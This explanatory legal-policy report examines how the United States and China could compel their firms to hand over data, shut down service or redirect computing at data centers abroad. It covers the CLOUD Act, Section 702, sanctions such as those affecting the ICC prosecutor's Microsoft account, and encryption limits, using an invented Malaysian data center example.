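# Legal power of the United States and China over their AI firms' data centers abroad

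## How a government can reach a data center beyond its borders

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power, cooling and network connections they need to run. Companies use data centers to store files, rent out computing time and, with specialized chips, train and run artificial intelligence models. Companies often run data centers in foreign countries. American firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google do this on a large scale, and Chinese firms such as Huawei and Alibaba do it on a smaller scale.

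Two governments have a claim on a data center controlled by a foreign firm. The host state is the country where the data center stands, and the home state is the firm's own country. The firm is often the operator, meaning it runs the data center or sells its computing service, and an operator may own neither the building nor the chips. The home state could order the firm to hand over what is stored on the machines, shut them down, or use them for work the government chooses. How much of this the United States or China could achieve depends on the wording of particular laws and on practical matters such as who has the passwords.

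### How many data centers have a foreign operator

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public reports on 775 data center projects outside the United States to find out how common this arrangement is. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI-assisted search engine, the same question about each of 193 countries. When that gave no clear answer, they searched Google and trade databases, and they checked every entry by hand. The projects, both planned and existing, are in 123 countries and represent about $360 billion of investment. The study counted a firm as an operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service, but not if it only lent money or sold hardware. Few projects publish their chip counts, so the study used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

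| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese firms, inside and outside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Chinese firms, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic firms in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign firms | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

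American firms run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for 48% of the value, so their projects are larger than average. Chinese firms account for 5% of the value, most of it in China, so they seem almost absent abroad. Richardson and colleagues think the Chinese figures are too low because public information on Chinese projects is scarce. They also write that foreign firms operate about 53% of the value, but they seem to have added the American 48% and the Chinese 5%, which would count Chinese firms in China as foreign. If only Chinese firms' projects abroad are added to the American share, the total is about 49%.

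The biggest gap in the data is the projects without an identified operator. Many are probably planned sites whose operators had not yet been announced. The American share of this sample is 48%, and it would rise to 84% if American firms ended up running all of these projects. The search question also included the phrase "sovereign compute projects", so ordinary commercial sites may be underrepresented. The count excludes projects announced after the third quarter of 2024. The conference version by Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) has the same title, cut-off and figures.

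Richardson and colleagues estimate that the American government has some legal claim on 76% of the world's computing capacity, either because the machines are in the United States or because an American firm operates them. They start with the 54% that Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, places inside the United States, then add 48% of the remaining 46%. The estimate is rough because it treats a share of money as a share of capacity, and because the Synergy release is about hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the biggest cloud firms. Richardson and colleagues also warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control. In their account, whether a government can use its claim to get data or shut down the machines depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

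### One building, several companies

A data center can seldom be tied to just one company or government. Richardson and colleagues recorded the operators, sponsors, hardware suppliers and owners of 775 projects, and in 537 of them at least one of these was a foreign government or company.

From here on, this report uses an invented example of a data center in Malaysia. A Malaysian property company, the landlord, owns the building and leases it out. Another Malaysian company owns the chips and employs local technicians to guard the doors and replace failed parts. It sells computing time to tenants, including a Malaysian bank that keeps customer records there and an AI developer that trains models there. This second company is a subsidiary of a company in another country. Engineers at the parent's headquarters hold the administrator accounts, install software updates and decide which tenant's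 programs run on which machines. The subsidiary signs the contracts and the parent runs the computers, so together they are the operator.

Each of these parties can do something the others cannot. The landlord can lock the doors or cut the power, but it cannot read the bank's files. The technicians can remove a disk, but they cannot read it if the bank has encrypted it. The parent company's engineers can suspend the bank's account remotely in a few minutes.

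### Branches and subsidiaries

A company can operate abroad through a branch or a subsidiary. A foreign branch is an office of the same legal company, so its contracts and property are the parent's. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company under the host state's law that the parent owns or controls. Multinationals typically choose subsidiaries, according to the encyclopedia entry *Multinational Corporations, Global Markets, and the Constitution*, and under international law a corporation has the nationality of the country that incorporated it. The subsidiary in the example is therefore Malaysian, regardless of who owns its shares.

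That is the usual rule, though states differ somewhat. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, notes that many common-law countries look to the place of incorporation and many civil-law countries to the company's seat, while some states, for some purposes, look to the people in control. Only the control test would let a home state treat the Malaysian subsidiary as its own, and other governments have contested that test. When the United States tried to make foreign subsidiaries of American companies follow American restrictions on exports to third countries, several governments protested, and some passed blocking statutes, which forbid firms to obey certain foreign orders.

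American sanctions rules treat companies' foreign branches and foreign subsidiaries differently. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers the sanctions, tells companies that every firm incorporated in the United States must comply, and so must its foreign branches. Foreign subsidiaries must comply only under certain programs, including those on Cuba and Iran. For the Cuba program, OFAC's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985) covers any company that Americans own or control, "wherever organized or doing business". The Iran program has covered foreign subsidiaries only since 2012, when OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* put a new act of Congress into effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign company that an American person owns or controls may not knowingly deal with the Iranian government where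 an American could not.

If the Malaysian data center were a branch of an American company, it would have to comply with every American sanctions program, but as a subsidiary it falls outside most of them. However, OFAC also requires everyone inside the United States to comply, so the subsidiary might lawfully sell computing time to a customer on a sanctions list while the engineers who run its machines from an American office could not lawfully help.

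### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers distinguish a state's authority to make rules for conduct (jurisdiction to prescribe), to carry those rules out (jurisdiction to enforce), and to put people before its courts (jurisdiction to adjudicate). The first two have very different reach.

A state may make rules wherever it has a "genuine connection" to the matter, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*. Two kinds of connection matter most for data centers. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate people, property and conduct on its own soil, so Malaysia may regulate a data center in Malaysia and everyone in it. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. The United States relies on this principle when it prohibits American businesses from bribing foreign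 officials abroad. A state may also have other grounds, such as conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, but its claim over its firms' equipment abroad rests mainly on nationality.

These claims overlap, and no rule determines which prevails when, for example, the United States and Malaysia give a company conflicting orders. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law by American scholars and practitioners, proposed that each state in such a conflict weigh the other's interest and defer if that interest was "clearly greater". The Institute's later Fourth Restatement rejected the view that international law imposes this duty, because it found too little support in what states do.

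Enforcement is much more restricted. According to Oxman, a state may not send agents to seize people or property in another state's territory, or to perform a governmental act there, without that state's consent. Malaysian police can enter the data center with a warrant, but American marshals and Chinese police cannot do so unless Malaysia consents.

The line is less clear when a government pressures a parent company at home in order to change something abroad. A fine that an American court imposes on an American company is enforcement on American soil, and on that view is unobjectionable. Meessen (1988), in *Conflicts of Jurisdiction Under the New Restatement*, argued that treating enforcement as a separate category obscures the real issue, which is always whether the state had the authority to make the underlying rule. On Meessen's approach, Malaysia could accept that the court had power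 over the parent and still object that the United States had no authority to regulate a Malaysian company. Oxman observes that merely passing a statute can prompt a diplomatic protest, before any enforcement, because the statute carries the threat of enforcement.

### The American presumption against reaching abroad

International law gives states wide latitude to apply their laws abroad, so the limits that matter in an American court come mostly from American law. The main one is that courts presume a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law*.

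Courts apply the presumption in two steps. They first look for a "clear, affirmative indication" that the law applies abroad, as the Supreme Court put it in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). The clearest indication is an express statement in the law. In 1991, for example, Congress amended the law against employment discrimination to protect American citizens working in foreign countries. The amendment exempts discrimination that the host country's law requires, and foreign employers that no American company controls. Congress can therefore extend a law to foreign subsidiaries, and make it yield to host-country law, if it says so explicitly.

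If there is no such indication, the court asks what the provision is mainly about (what the Supreme Court calls its "focus") and whether the relevant events took place in the United States. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), a lower court had applied American trademark law to all of a foreign company's infringing conduct abroad. The Supreme Court disagreed and held, by five votes to four, that conduct relevant to the focus must itself occur in the United States.

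The presumption against extraterritoriality can be hard to apply to a data center. Suppose a statute regulates what a computing company does with customers' files but doesn't mention foreign countries. If an engineer in Seattle copies a file from a disk in Malaysia, it is unclear whether the relevant conduct happened in Seattle or Malaysia. Microsoft and the Justice Department litigated a version of this question for years, over emails on a server in Ireland, until Congress settled it with the CLOUD Act of 2018. The presumption is a weak protection for host states because it is only a rule for interpreting statutes, and Congress can override it with one sentence.

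### Getting results without police on the spot

A home state can reach a data center in Malaysia without having anyone there by ordering the parent company to act, because the parent's offices, bank accounts and managers are subject to its courts. The US sanctions on Iran show the possible penalties for refusing. Under the penalty rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the Treasury may impose a civil penalty on an American parent if a foreign company it owns or controls breaks the prohibition, even if the parent itself made no forbidden sale. A criminal conviction under the same regulations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, so a manager has reason to consider the risk of prison when deciding whether to fight an order.

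The parent company then has two ways to comply. It can use its rights as owner to instruct the subsidiary's directors and replace them if they refuse, but this takes time, and directors in Malaysia have to consider Malaysian law. It can also run the machines from another country through accounts, keys and software updates. Whoever holds the administrator accounts can copy stored files, suspend a tenant or reassign machines to another job, and nobody in the building has to agree or even know.

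*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists what American cloud providers control as "accounts, updates, encryption, and infrastructure", which covers most of what foreign governments worry about. The providers have started to sell versions of their services that give them less of this control. Residents of the European Union run Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, and Google offers a cloud that can work with no outside connection. Chavez thinks such arrangements can slow a cutoff of service and make it harder to hide, but cannot stop one, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. That seems right for a service that depends on continuing supply from the American firm. It is less obvious for a fully disconnected site, which could presumably keep running for some time on the software it already has.

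Remote administration also makes it less clear how the rule against governmental acts on foreign soil applies. The engineer at headquarters is a private employee and never leaves the country. Malaysia could still argue that a government acts in Malaysia when it compels her to wipe or lock machines there. The home state would answer that it only gave an order to one of its own companies.

### Three acts, three different powers

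The law and the engineering differ for each of these three acts, so a government that can compel one may not be able to compel the others. Each act therefore needs its own definition.

- **To hand over** is to give a government stored data, administrator access or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and allow whoever has them to run it.
- **To shut down** is to stop serving a customer, or to stop a service or a whole facility.
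- **To redirect** is to move computing capacity from its present users to work that the government chooses.

As Chavez points out, the US government relies on different statutes to make a firm hand over data and to make it cut off a customer. It compels disclosure under the CLOUD Act and foreign-intelligence surveillance law, and cutoffs under sanctions and export-control law. An official with the authority to demand a customer's records cannot close the customer's account on that authority alone.

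To redirect a data center's chips to its own use, a government needs a law under which it can order a company to perform work and put that work ahead of customers who already have contracts. Sanctions and export controls mainly prohibit a firm from supplying someone. They can leave chips idle, but they don't oblige the firm to give those chips to the Pentagon or a state laboratory.

The practical obstacles to handing over data and cutting off service differ just as much. If the Malaysian bank encrypts its records and keeps the only key, the parent can hand over only encrypted files, but it can still lock the bank out. Encryption protects less once the service has to process the data, so the AI developer, whose models run on the chips all day, is more exposed than a customer who only stores archives. Conversely, a parent that has lost its connection to the site cannot shut anything down, but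 it can hand over any backup it keeps at headquarters.

Redirecting a data center requires the most cooperation. The machines must keep running for weeks or months on a job that Malaysia may not want, using Malaysian electricity and technicians. The staff could stop the job by unplugging the cables, but that would not help against a shutdown.

Administrator access is the only route that would give a government the technical means for all three acts, though its legal authority might still cover only one. A government that obtained the parent company's administrator accounts could suspend tenants or start its own programs without asking the company again.

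### The Malaysian data center with an American and a Chinese parent

If the parent is American, the United States may regulate it as a US national and its engineers as people on US territory. The US claim to regulate the subsidiary rests on the parent's control of it, a basis for jurisdiction that other governments dispute, and American courts require a statute that clearly covers foreign subsidiaries. But the government may not need authority over the subsidiary, because the parent's engineers can copy the bank's files, suspend its account or reassign the developer's chips from an office in the United States. Whether the government could order them to do any of these things depends on the statute. If it could, Malaysia's police could protect the building, the disks and the power supply, but not the accounts.

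If the parent company in this example were Chinese instead of American, its engineers would be in China, and its managers and main assets would be within reach of Chinese authorities. China may invoke the nationality principle just as the United States does. The American presumption would not apply, because it governs only how American courts read American statutes. Richardson and colleagues write that both countries have laws compelling their companies to answer government requests for data wherever the data is, though their reading of Chinese law needs checking against the text. The United States could also be involved as a third government, because it claims authority over American-designed chips through its export controls even when no American company is present in the data center. Richardson and colleagues found some of these chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

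## Microsoft's Irish server and the CLOUD Act

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails after an independent judge found probable cause to link them to a drug crime. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails because it kept them on a server in Dublin, although its staff could have copied them without leaving the United States. The warrant was issued under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets out when investigators can make email and cloud companies disclose their customers' files. Microsoft argued that this law did not apply to a server in Ireland.

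Microsoft won in July 2016. A federal appeals court in New York applied the presumption against extraterritoriality, found no sign that Congress had meant these warrants to work abroad, and treated the copying as taking place in Dublin. The U.S. Department of Justice, which lost the appeal, notes in its 2019 white paper *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* that no court had read the act this way in thirty years and that many other American courts disagreed. Other companies nevertheless began to refuse warrants for files on foreign servers, even when the crime was in the United States and the suspects were American.

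The government took the case to the Supreme Court. Before the justices ruled, Congress passed the *CLOUD Act* (2018), short for Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data, which requires providers to disclose customers' files wherever they store them. The government obtained a new warrant under it, and on April 17, 2018 the Court declared the case moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. The justices therefore never decided whether the 1986 law applied to data stored in Dublin.

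People still disagree about whether the CLOUD Act gave the government a new power. The Justice Department insists that it only clarified the law. Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog, calls it an expansion in an article by Alexander Berengaut, who had represented Microsoft in the Irish case. Both descriptions seem fair, because the act reversed the law in courts bound by the 2016 ruling but changed little in the many courts that had rejected that ruling.

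### The wording of section 2713

One sentence of the CLOUD Act, now section 2713 of title 18 of the United States Code, ended the Irish dispute. It applies to "a provider of electronic communication service or remote computing service". An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, so the term covers email and phone companies. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing over a network, which describes a cloud company.

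The U.S. Department of Justice adds that a company is not a provider merely because it has some dealings with the internet, and gives certain online shops as an example. The boundary is less clear for a firm that runs online shops for others. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026), a Canadian policy report, classifies Shopify as a remote computing service because merchants store and process their data on its platform.

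The operator of the Malaysian data center fits the definition because it sells storage and computing time to the public. The landlord only leases out a building, so it does not fit. A company that uses its own chips only to train its own models isn't offering the public anything with those chips either, which matters for model weights.

Section 2713 creates no new kind of order. It requires providers to "comply with the obligations of this chapter", meaning the warrants and other demands that the Stored Communications Act already allowed. For messages in storage for 180 days or less, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a warrant for the contents. To get one, investigators must describe what they want and swear to facts showing probable cause that a specific crime occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. A judge must then approve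 the warrant. An investigator could therefore ask for one tenant's records at the Malaysian site, but not for a copy of every disk in the building.

The CLOUD Act covers the contents of communications and "any record or other information pertaining to a customer or subscriber". This includes a customer's emails and files, as well as the provider's records about the customer, such as billing details.

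The provider must disclose this material if it is within the provider's "possession, custody, or control", even if someone else owns it. The bank owns its records, for example, but the operator still has them. The U.S. Department of Justice takes its reading of "control" from the official commentary on the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 parties. Under that reading, a company controls data abroad if it can "freely control production of the data" from inside the country that issued the order.

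The last part of the sentence removes Microsoft's defense by applying the duty "regardless of whether such communication, record, or other information is located" inside or outside the United States. The government's argument for this rule is that large providers move files between countries automatically and sometimes split them up, so an investigator may not be able to tell which government to ask for help. By the time a request reaches the right country, the file may have moved.

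That argument works well for a global email service but less well for the Malaysian bank, which chose a local data center and knows where its records are. Section 2713 makes no exception for customers like the bank. The Justice Department points out that the Budapest Convention has no such exception either. The department also lists 16 countries, including France, Ireland and Brazil, that claim authority to demand data stored abroad.

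### When a parent company controls its subsidiary's data

The operator in the Malaysian example consists of two companies, an American parent and its Malaysian subsidiary. If an American court sends a warrant to the parent, the parent could object that the data belongs to the business of the subsidiary, a separate company. Whether the objection succeeds would depend on how the court interprets the word "control".

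American courts do not all use the same test for whether a company controls data. According to Inside Privacy, a company has control when it has the legal right to get the information or, in some courts, just the practical ability to get it. Courts have frequently found that parents can compel their subsidiaries to provide information, but less often that a subsidiary can obtain data from its parent. Courts also consider whether the company that received the order uses the data in its ordinary business. The U.S. Department of Justice says only that the question depends on the facts and that the analysis is the same whatever the corporate structure.

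In the Malaysian example, the parent would probably lose because its engineers hold the administrator accounts, which give it the practical ability to copy the bank's files. A stricter court might ask whether the parent has a legal right to the files, and would then look at the service contract between the two companies and the parent's power to instruct the directors.

The parent's position would be much better if the subsidiary ran the site with its own staff and passwords, and headquarters could not log in. A court might still think that owning the shares was enough, but an order would have to go through the directors in Malaysia. A company that wants to keep foreign data out of an American warrant's reach therefore has to change who can log in, as well as which company signs the contracts.

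The CLOUD Act applies to providers within the jurisdiction of American courts, even if the parent company is foreign. Inside Privacy describes two ways a foreign firm can come under that jurisdiction. It can have an American subsidiary, which investigators can serve with a warrant for any data the subsidiary controls, including data the parent holds. Alternatively, it can do enough business with Americans. In *Plixer v. Scrutinizer*, an appeals court found jurisdiction over a German cloud provider because it had regularly sold to American customers through its website.

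The Justice Department presents this requirement of sufficient contact with the United States as a real limit, rooted in the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Balsillie Papers disputes that, drawing on an article by the legal scholar Tim Cochrane. Federal courts can add up a company's contacts with the whole country, and it is unclear whether foreign companies have due process rights at all. Under either view, a Chinese cloud company with many American customers could receive a warrant for files in Malaysia. But if it had no staff or assets in the United States, an American court could do little to make it comply.

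### Asking a court to cancel the order

A provider that receives a warrant for a foreign customer's data may face a foreign law that forbids disclosure. The CLOUD Act lets the provider ask a court to cancel or narrow ("quash or modify") the warrant, but the procedure depends on whether the foreign country has signed an agreement with the United States.

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can challenge a warrant by filing a motion within 14 days of receiving it. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not an American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking a foreign country's law. The procedure is available only if that country has an agreement with the United States under the Act and its own laws give providers similar opportunities to object.

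The judge can cancel or narrow the warrant only after finding that disclosure really would break the foreign law, that the customer is indeed a foreigner living abroad, and that "the interests of justice" favor the provider. For that last finding Congress listed what the judge should weigh. Lawyers call this a comity analysis, comity being the respect that courts of one country show to the laws of another. The factors are:

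- the interests of the United States, including the investigators' interest in the data;
- the foreign government's interest in preventing the disclosure;
- the penalties that the provider or its employees would be likely to face abroad;
- the customer's location, nationality and connection to the United States;
- the provider's own ties to the United States;
- how important the data is to the investigation;
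- whether investigators could get it in time by a route that does less harm;
- the foreign authority's interest, if the United States is seeking the data on its behalf.

The fifth factor counts against any large American cloud company because of its very strong ties to the United States. The third gives host states some influence over the result, since heavy penalties under their laws strengthen the provider's argument. While the judge considers the motion, the provider has to preserve the data but normally doesn't have to hand it over.

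Malaysia has no such agreement, so the operator would have to use the older, judge-made comity doctrine, which the CLOUD Act leaves in place. Inside Privacy lists similar considerations: how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it is available another way, and how much each country's interests would suffer. By 2019, providers had seldom brought these challenges and had rarely won them. The act pauses the handover of data only for motions under the new procedure, so a provider arguing for Malaysia's law would have to ask the judge for a delay.

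A warrant that cites evidence of a serious crime is hard to resist under either procedure. The U.S. Department of Justice says prosecutors can narrow a request to avoid a conflict with foreign law, or ask the foreign government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement by which countries collect evidence for each other. Treaty requests can take many months. The European Union already faces this conflict because Article 48 of its data protection regulation restricts disclosures to foreign courts.

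### The agreements with Britain and Australia

As of July 2026 the United States had CLOUD Act agreements in force with the United Kingdom and Australia, according to Chavez. It was also negotiating one with Canada, according to Balsillie Papers in March.

The agreements exist mainly because foreign governments want data from American companies. When two British residents plan a crime over an American email service, British police need the company's data, which American law used to stop it from giving them directly. Under an agreement, each country removes the legal barriers that would stop its companies from answering the other's orders, so British police can send a British order straight to the American company. The Justice Department expected foreign governments to benefit more than the United States, which receives many more requests than it sends.

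The CLOUD Act requires each foreign order to concern a serious crime, identify a particular person or account, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. The orders may not target Americans or people in the United States. A partner country may negotiate the same protection for its own residents, but the act does not guarantee it.

For a host state worried about American access, an agreement has mixed effects. The provider gains the statutory motion, and it may tell the partner government that a warrant for one of its residents exists, even under a gag order. But the agreement also removes the partner's legal objections to American orders that fall within its terms. Because the motion depends on such an objection, it is useful only against American orders outside the agreement, which the United States can still issue. Cochrane, whose argument Balsillie Papers adopts,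 goes further, saying that a country that signs consents to American orders reaching into its territory and so weakens any later complaint. The Justice Department answers that the agreements do not extend any country's jurisdiction.

### Customer data, model weights and the machines

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act decades before companies rented out chips to train AI models. At an AI data center, the Act most clearly covers ordinary customer data. A bank's records, an AI developer's training files and the questions people type into a hosted chatbot are all material that a customer has given to a service for storage or processing. An American operator that controls this data must disclose it in response to a valid warrant.

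The act probably covers a customer's model weights too. The AI developer in Malaysia rents chips and keeps its trained model in the operator's storage, so the operator holds the weights as it would any other customer file. The act doesn't mention weights, and a lawyer could argue that a file of numbers no human wrote or sent is not a "communication". That argument seems weak because the act also covers "any record or other information pertaining to a customer".

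A warrant must seek evidence of a crime, however, which is a bigger obstacle. Investigators might obtain a model's weights if they suspected the developer of stealing them from a competitor, but not just because an agency wanted a good model. This limit matters more for weights than for emails because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

If the provider developed the model itself, the weights are its own property and don't concern any customer, so section 2713 doesn't apply. The government would need a different order, such as a grand jury subpoena, which demands documents from a company for a criminal investigation, or an ordinary search warrant if there is a copy in the United States. Storing the only copy in Malaysia might not keep the weights from the government, because the U.S. Department of Justice regards it as a long-established principle that a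 country can make a company within its jurisdiction produce data the company controls, wherever the data is.

If an AI company trains its model on rented machines, the weights are both its own property and a customer's file in the cloud company's storage. In principle, investigators could seek them from the cloud company without telling the developer. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should instead ask a business customer directly if that is practical and would not compromise the investigation. The department can change this policy, and the CLOUD Act itself contains no such rule.

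Whatever the material, section 2713 requires a provider only "to preserve, backup, or disclose" it. A preservation demand can stop the operator from deleting a tenant's files, and a backup means making a copy. Neither interferes with the tenant's computing. Under the CLOUD Act, an American judge could have the bank's records copied to an office in Seattle, but could not order the operator to lock the bank out or give the AI developer's chips to a government laboratory.

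### Section 702, the secret counterpart

Criminal investigators must suspect a crime and get a judge to approve each warrant. American intelligence agencies have had a broader tool, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let them target foreigners outside the United States to collect foreign intelligence without a court order for each person. The agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year under the program, according to Michigan Public (2026). The government claims that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on what they collect.

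Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The court checks that the rules for choosing targets are reasonably designed to pick out people abroad. Once it approves, the two officials send communications companies written directives that compel them to help with the collection.

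The program differs from a CLOUD Act warrant in three ways that matter to the Malaysian bank. The government can target the bank for foreign intelligence without suspecting it of a crime, and no judge reviews the bank's account individually. The company must also assist with surveillance, which can involve more than handing over stored files. When Congress last renewed the program in 2024, it widened the definition of companies that can receive directives to include many firms with access to equipment that stores or carries communications. Directives can therefore reach a firm that runs a data center as well as one that sells an email service.

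Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, the day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports. Collection did not stop that day because Congress had provided that any order, authorization or directive already issued would continue until it expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*.

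The surveillance court had approved the latest yearly certifications on March 17, 2026, so they run until March 2027. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that companies must keep obeying directives until then. It cites a 2008 precedent in which Yahoo refused to comply with a directive during the gap between Section 702 and its predecessor, and the court ruled that the directive remained valid.

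By late November 2026 Congress had not renewed the Section 702 program. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a hearing that month that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies would not start refusing to cooperate. The Intercept reported this, according to the Banner and Backbone newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

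Some lawmakers wanted to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defense bill, but advocacy groups led by Demand Progress opposed this (Starks 2026, *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill*). Unless Congress acts by March 17, 2027, the power to compel providers to help will expire. The agencies can still tap networks abroad themselves under Executive Order 12333, which Chavez notes requires no help from a provider.

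### How often the government uses these powers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google publish transparency reports on the government demands they receive. According to Chavez, Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 shows that it gave a European business customer's content to the American government. Chavez does not say whether the content was on a European server, so the case does not show that American investigators obtained data from a data center abroad.

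The reports reveal little about secret demands. American law allows companies to disclose national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay. The companies include sealed orders in their totals but cannot describe them. Chavez mentions no order for a model's weights, but the reports would not identify a sealed one.

Customers may also never learn they were affected. A provider can normally tell a customer about a warrant, but a judge can forbid this if notice might endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, or lead to the destruction of evidence. Justice Department policy generally limits such gag orders to a year. Google has challenged gag orders covering business customers' data in a federal appeals court on free speech grounds.

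The surveillance court's rulings can stay secret too. In the opinion behind its March 2026 approval, the court reportedly found fault with how analysts searched for Americans' messages. The government had until September 13 to publish the opinion or a summary but had published neither by late October, IBTimes UK reports.

Microsoft testified before the French Senate in June 2025. Balsillie Papers interprets the testimony as confirmation that a company within American jurisdiction must obey a valid American demand, whatever it has promised foreign customers by contract. Large providers do contest orders in court, and a company can promise to do so, but it can't guarantee that it will win.

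### What encryption keeps from the provider

A court order overrides a provider's promise not to disclose data, so a customer is best protected when the provider has nothing readable to disclose. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. Cloud companies often hold their customers' keys and can then unscramble files for an investigator, which they cannot do if the customer keeps the only key.

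The CLOUD Act does not change this. The U.S. Department of Justice calls it "encryption neutral", meaning it gives investigators no new authority to make a provider decrypt data and does not stop a provider from helping them do so. Investigators could still seek the key from the Malaysian bank, but if the bank does no business in the United States, they would probably need the Malaysian government's help.

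Customer-held keys generally don't hide metadata, such as who logged in, when, and how much data moved. They also stop protecting data when a computer has to work on it. An ordinary processor can't add up encrypted account balances, so the service must first decrypt the records into the machine's memory. While the records are in memory, they are readable on equipment the operator runs, and an engineer with enough access could copy them.

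Confidential computing is an attempt to close the second gap. The processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory that the operator's administrators can't read, and the customer releases the key only after checking that this area is genuine. Chavez writes that this is beginning to work for inference (running a finished model) but is not yet a complete answer for large-scale training. One likely reason is that training spreads a job over many chips that constantly exchange data, so the connections between them need protection too. The AI developer in Malaysia could therefore shield its users' questions better than the weights it is still training.

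It is unclear whether the American government could make an operator exploit this moment of exposure. Prosecutors could argue that an operator able to copy readable data from memory controls that data and so must disclose it. The operator could reply that the Stored Communications Act covers what it stores, and that it has no duty to build a tool to capture data in use. Section 2713 doesn't settle the question. The operator's reply would be weaker against a directive under Section 702, because that law requires companies to help collect data as well as disclose what they have.

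## The International Criminal Court's email and the sanctions power

Sanctions can make a provider stop serving a customer, which a CLOUD Act warrant cannot do. One set of sanctions has already affected the cloud service of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offenses.

In 2024 the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, sought arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister. On February 6, 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan by executive order. According to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, on the news site Justice Info, the Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss email provider.

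### Who disconnected the prosecutor

Microsoft told Danish media in a statement that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in touch with the ICC since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". The company's president, Brad Smith, gave journalists the same denial, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft did not make clear in either denial who had disconnected Khan.

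British members of Parliament put that question to Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, on February 10, 2026. He answered that the ICC, not Microsoft, had made the decision (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, transcript, 2026). When one member objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction, Milward replied, "We did," and added that the court, like Parliament, can switch its own users on and off.

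Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose service entirely. If that reporting is right, the earlier denials may still be literally true, because the court's own administrators could have switched off his account while everyone else's email kept working. But they would have done so because Microsoft had threatened to end its service.

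The sanctions named Khan, not the court, but they put the whole court's service at risk because the order forbids Americans to provide services to a sanctioned person or for that person's benefit. Khan was using services that the court bought from Microsoft. Microsoft could remove the risk by getting the court to disconnect him or by ending its service to the court.

Chavez compares the episode with that of MBaer, a Swiss bank. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against losing its Swiss license and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalized the measure. MBaer was already in trouble with its own regulator, so the proposal was not the only cause, but both cases suggest that a government can get much of the effect of a cutoff before it orders one.

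### What wider sanctions would stop

The United States added four ICC judges to the sanctions list in June 2025, two deputy prosecutors and two more judges in August, and another two judges in December. The total was still 11 people in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *ICC bureau says Khan should be fired for inappropriate sexual relationship*. The court's member states have since dismissed its prosecutor, Karim Khan, with 82 of 125 voting to remove him over allegations of sexual misconduct unrelated to the sanctions. He denies the allegations, AFP reported in *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026).

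Benjamin Thorne, a criminal law scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the sanctions on individuals slowed the prosecutor's office for some months but did not stop its investigations. According to Reuters, the Trump administration was considering sanctions on the court itself in September 2025. Those would be far more serious. The prosecutor's office manages its evidence on RelativityOne, cloud software from a Chicago company, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract. It stores evidence with eVault, a Boston company, and Microsoft helped build the system that connects them. An order against the court would forbid all three companies to continue providing services to it without a license.

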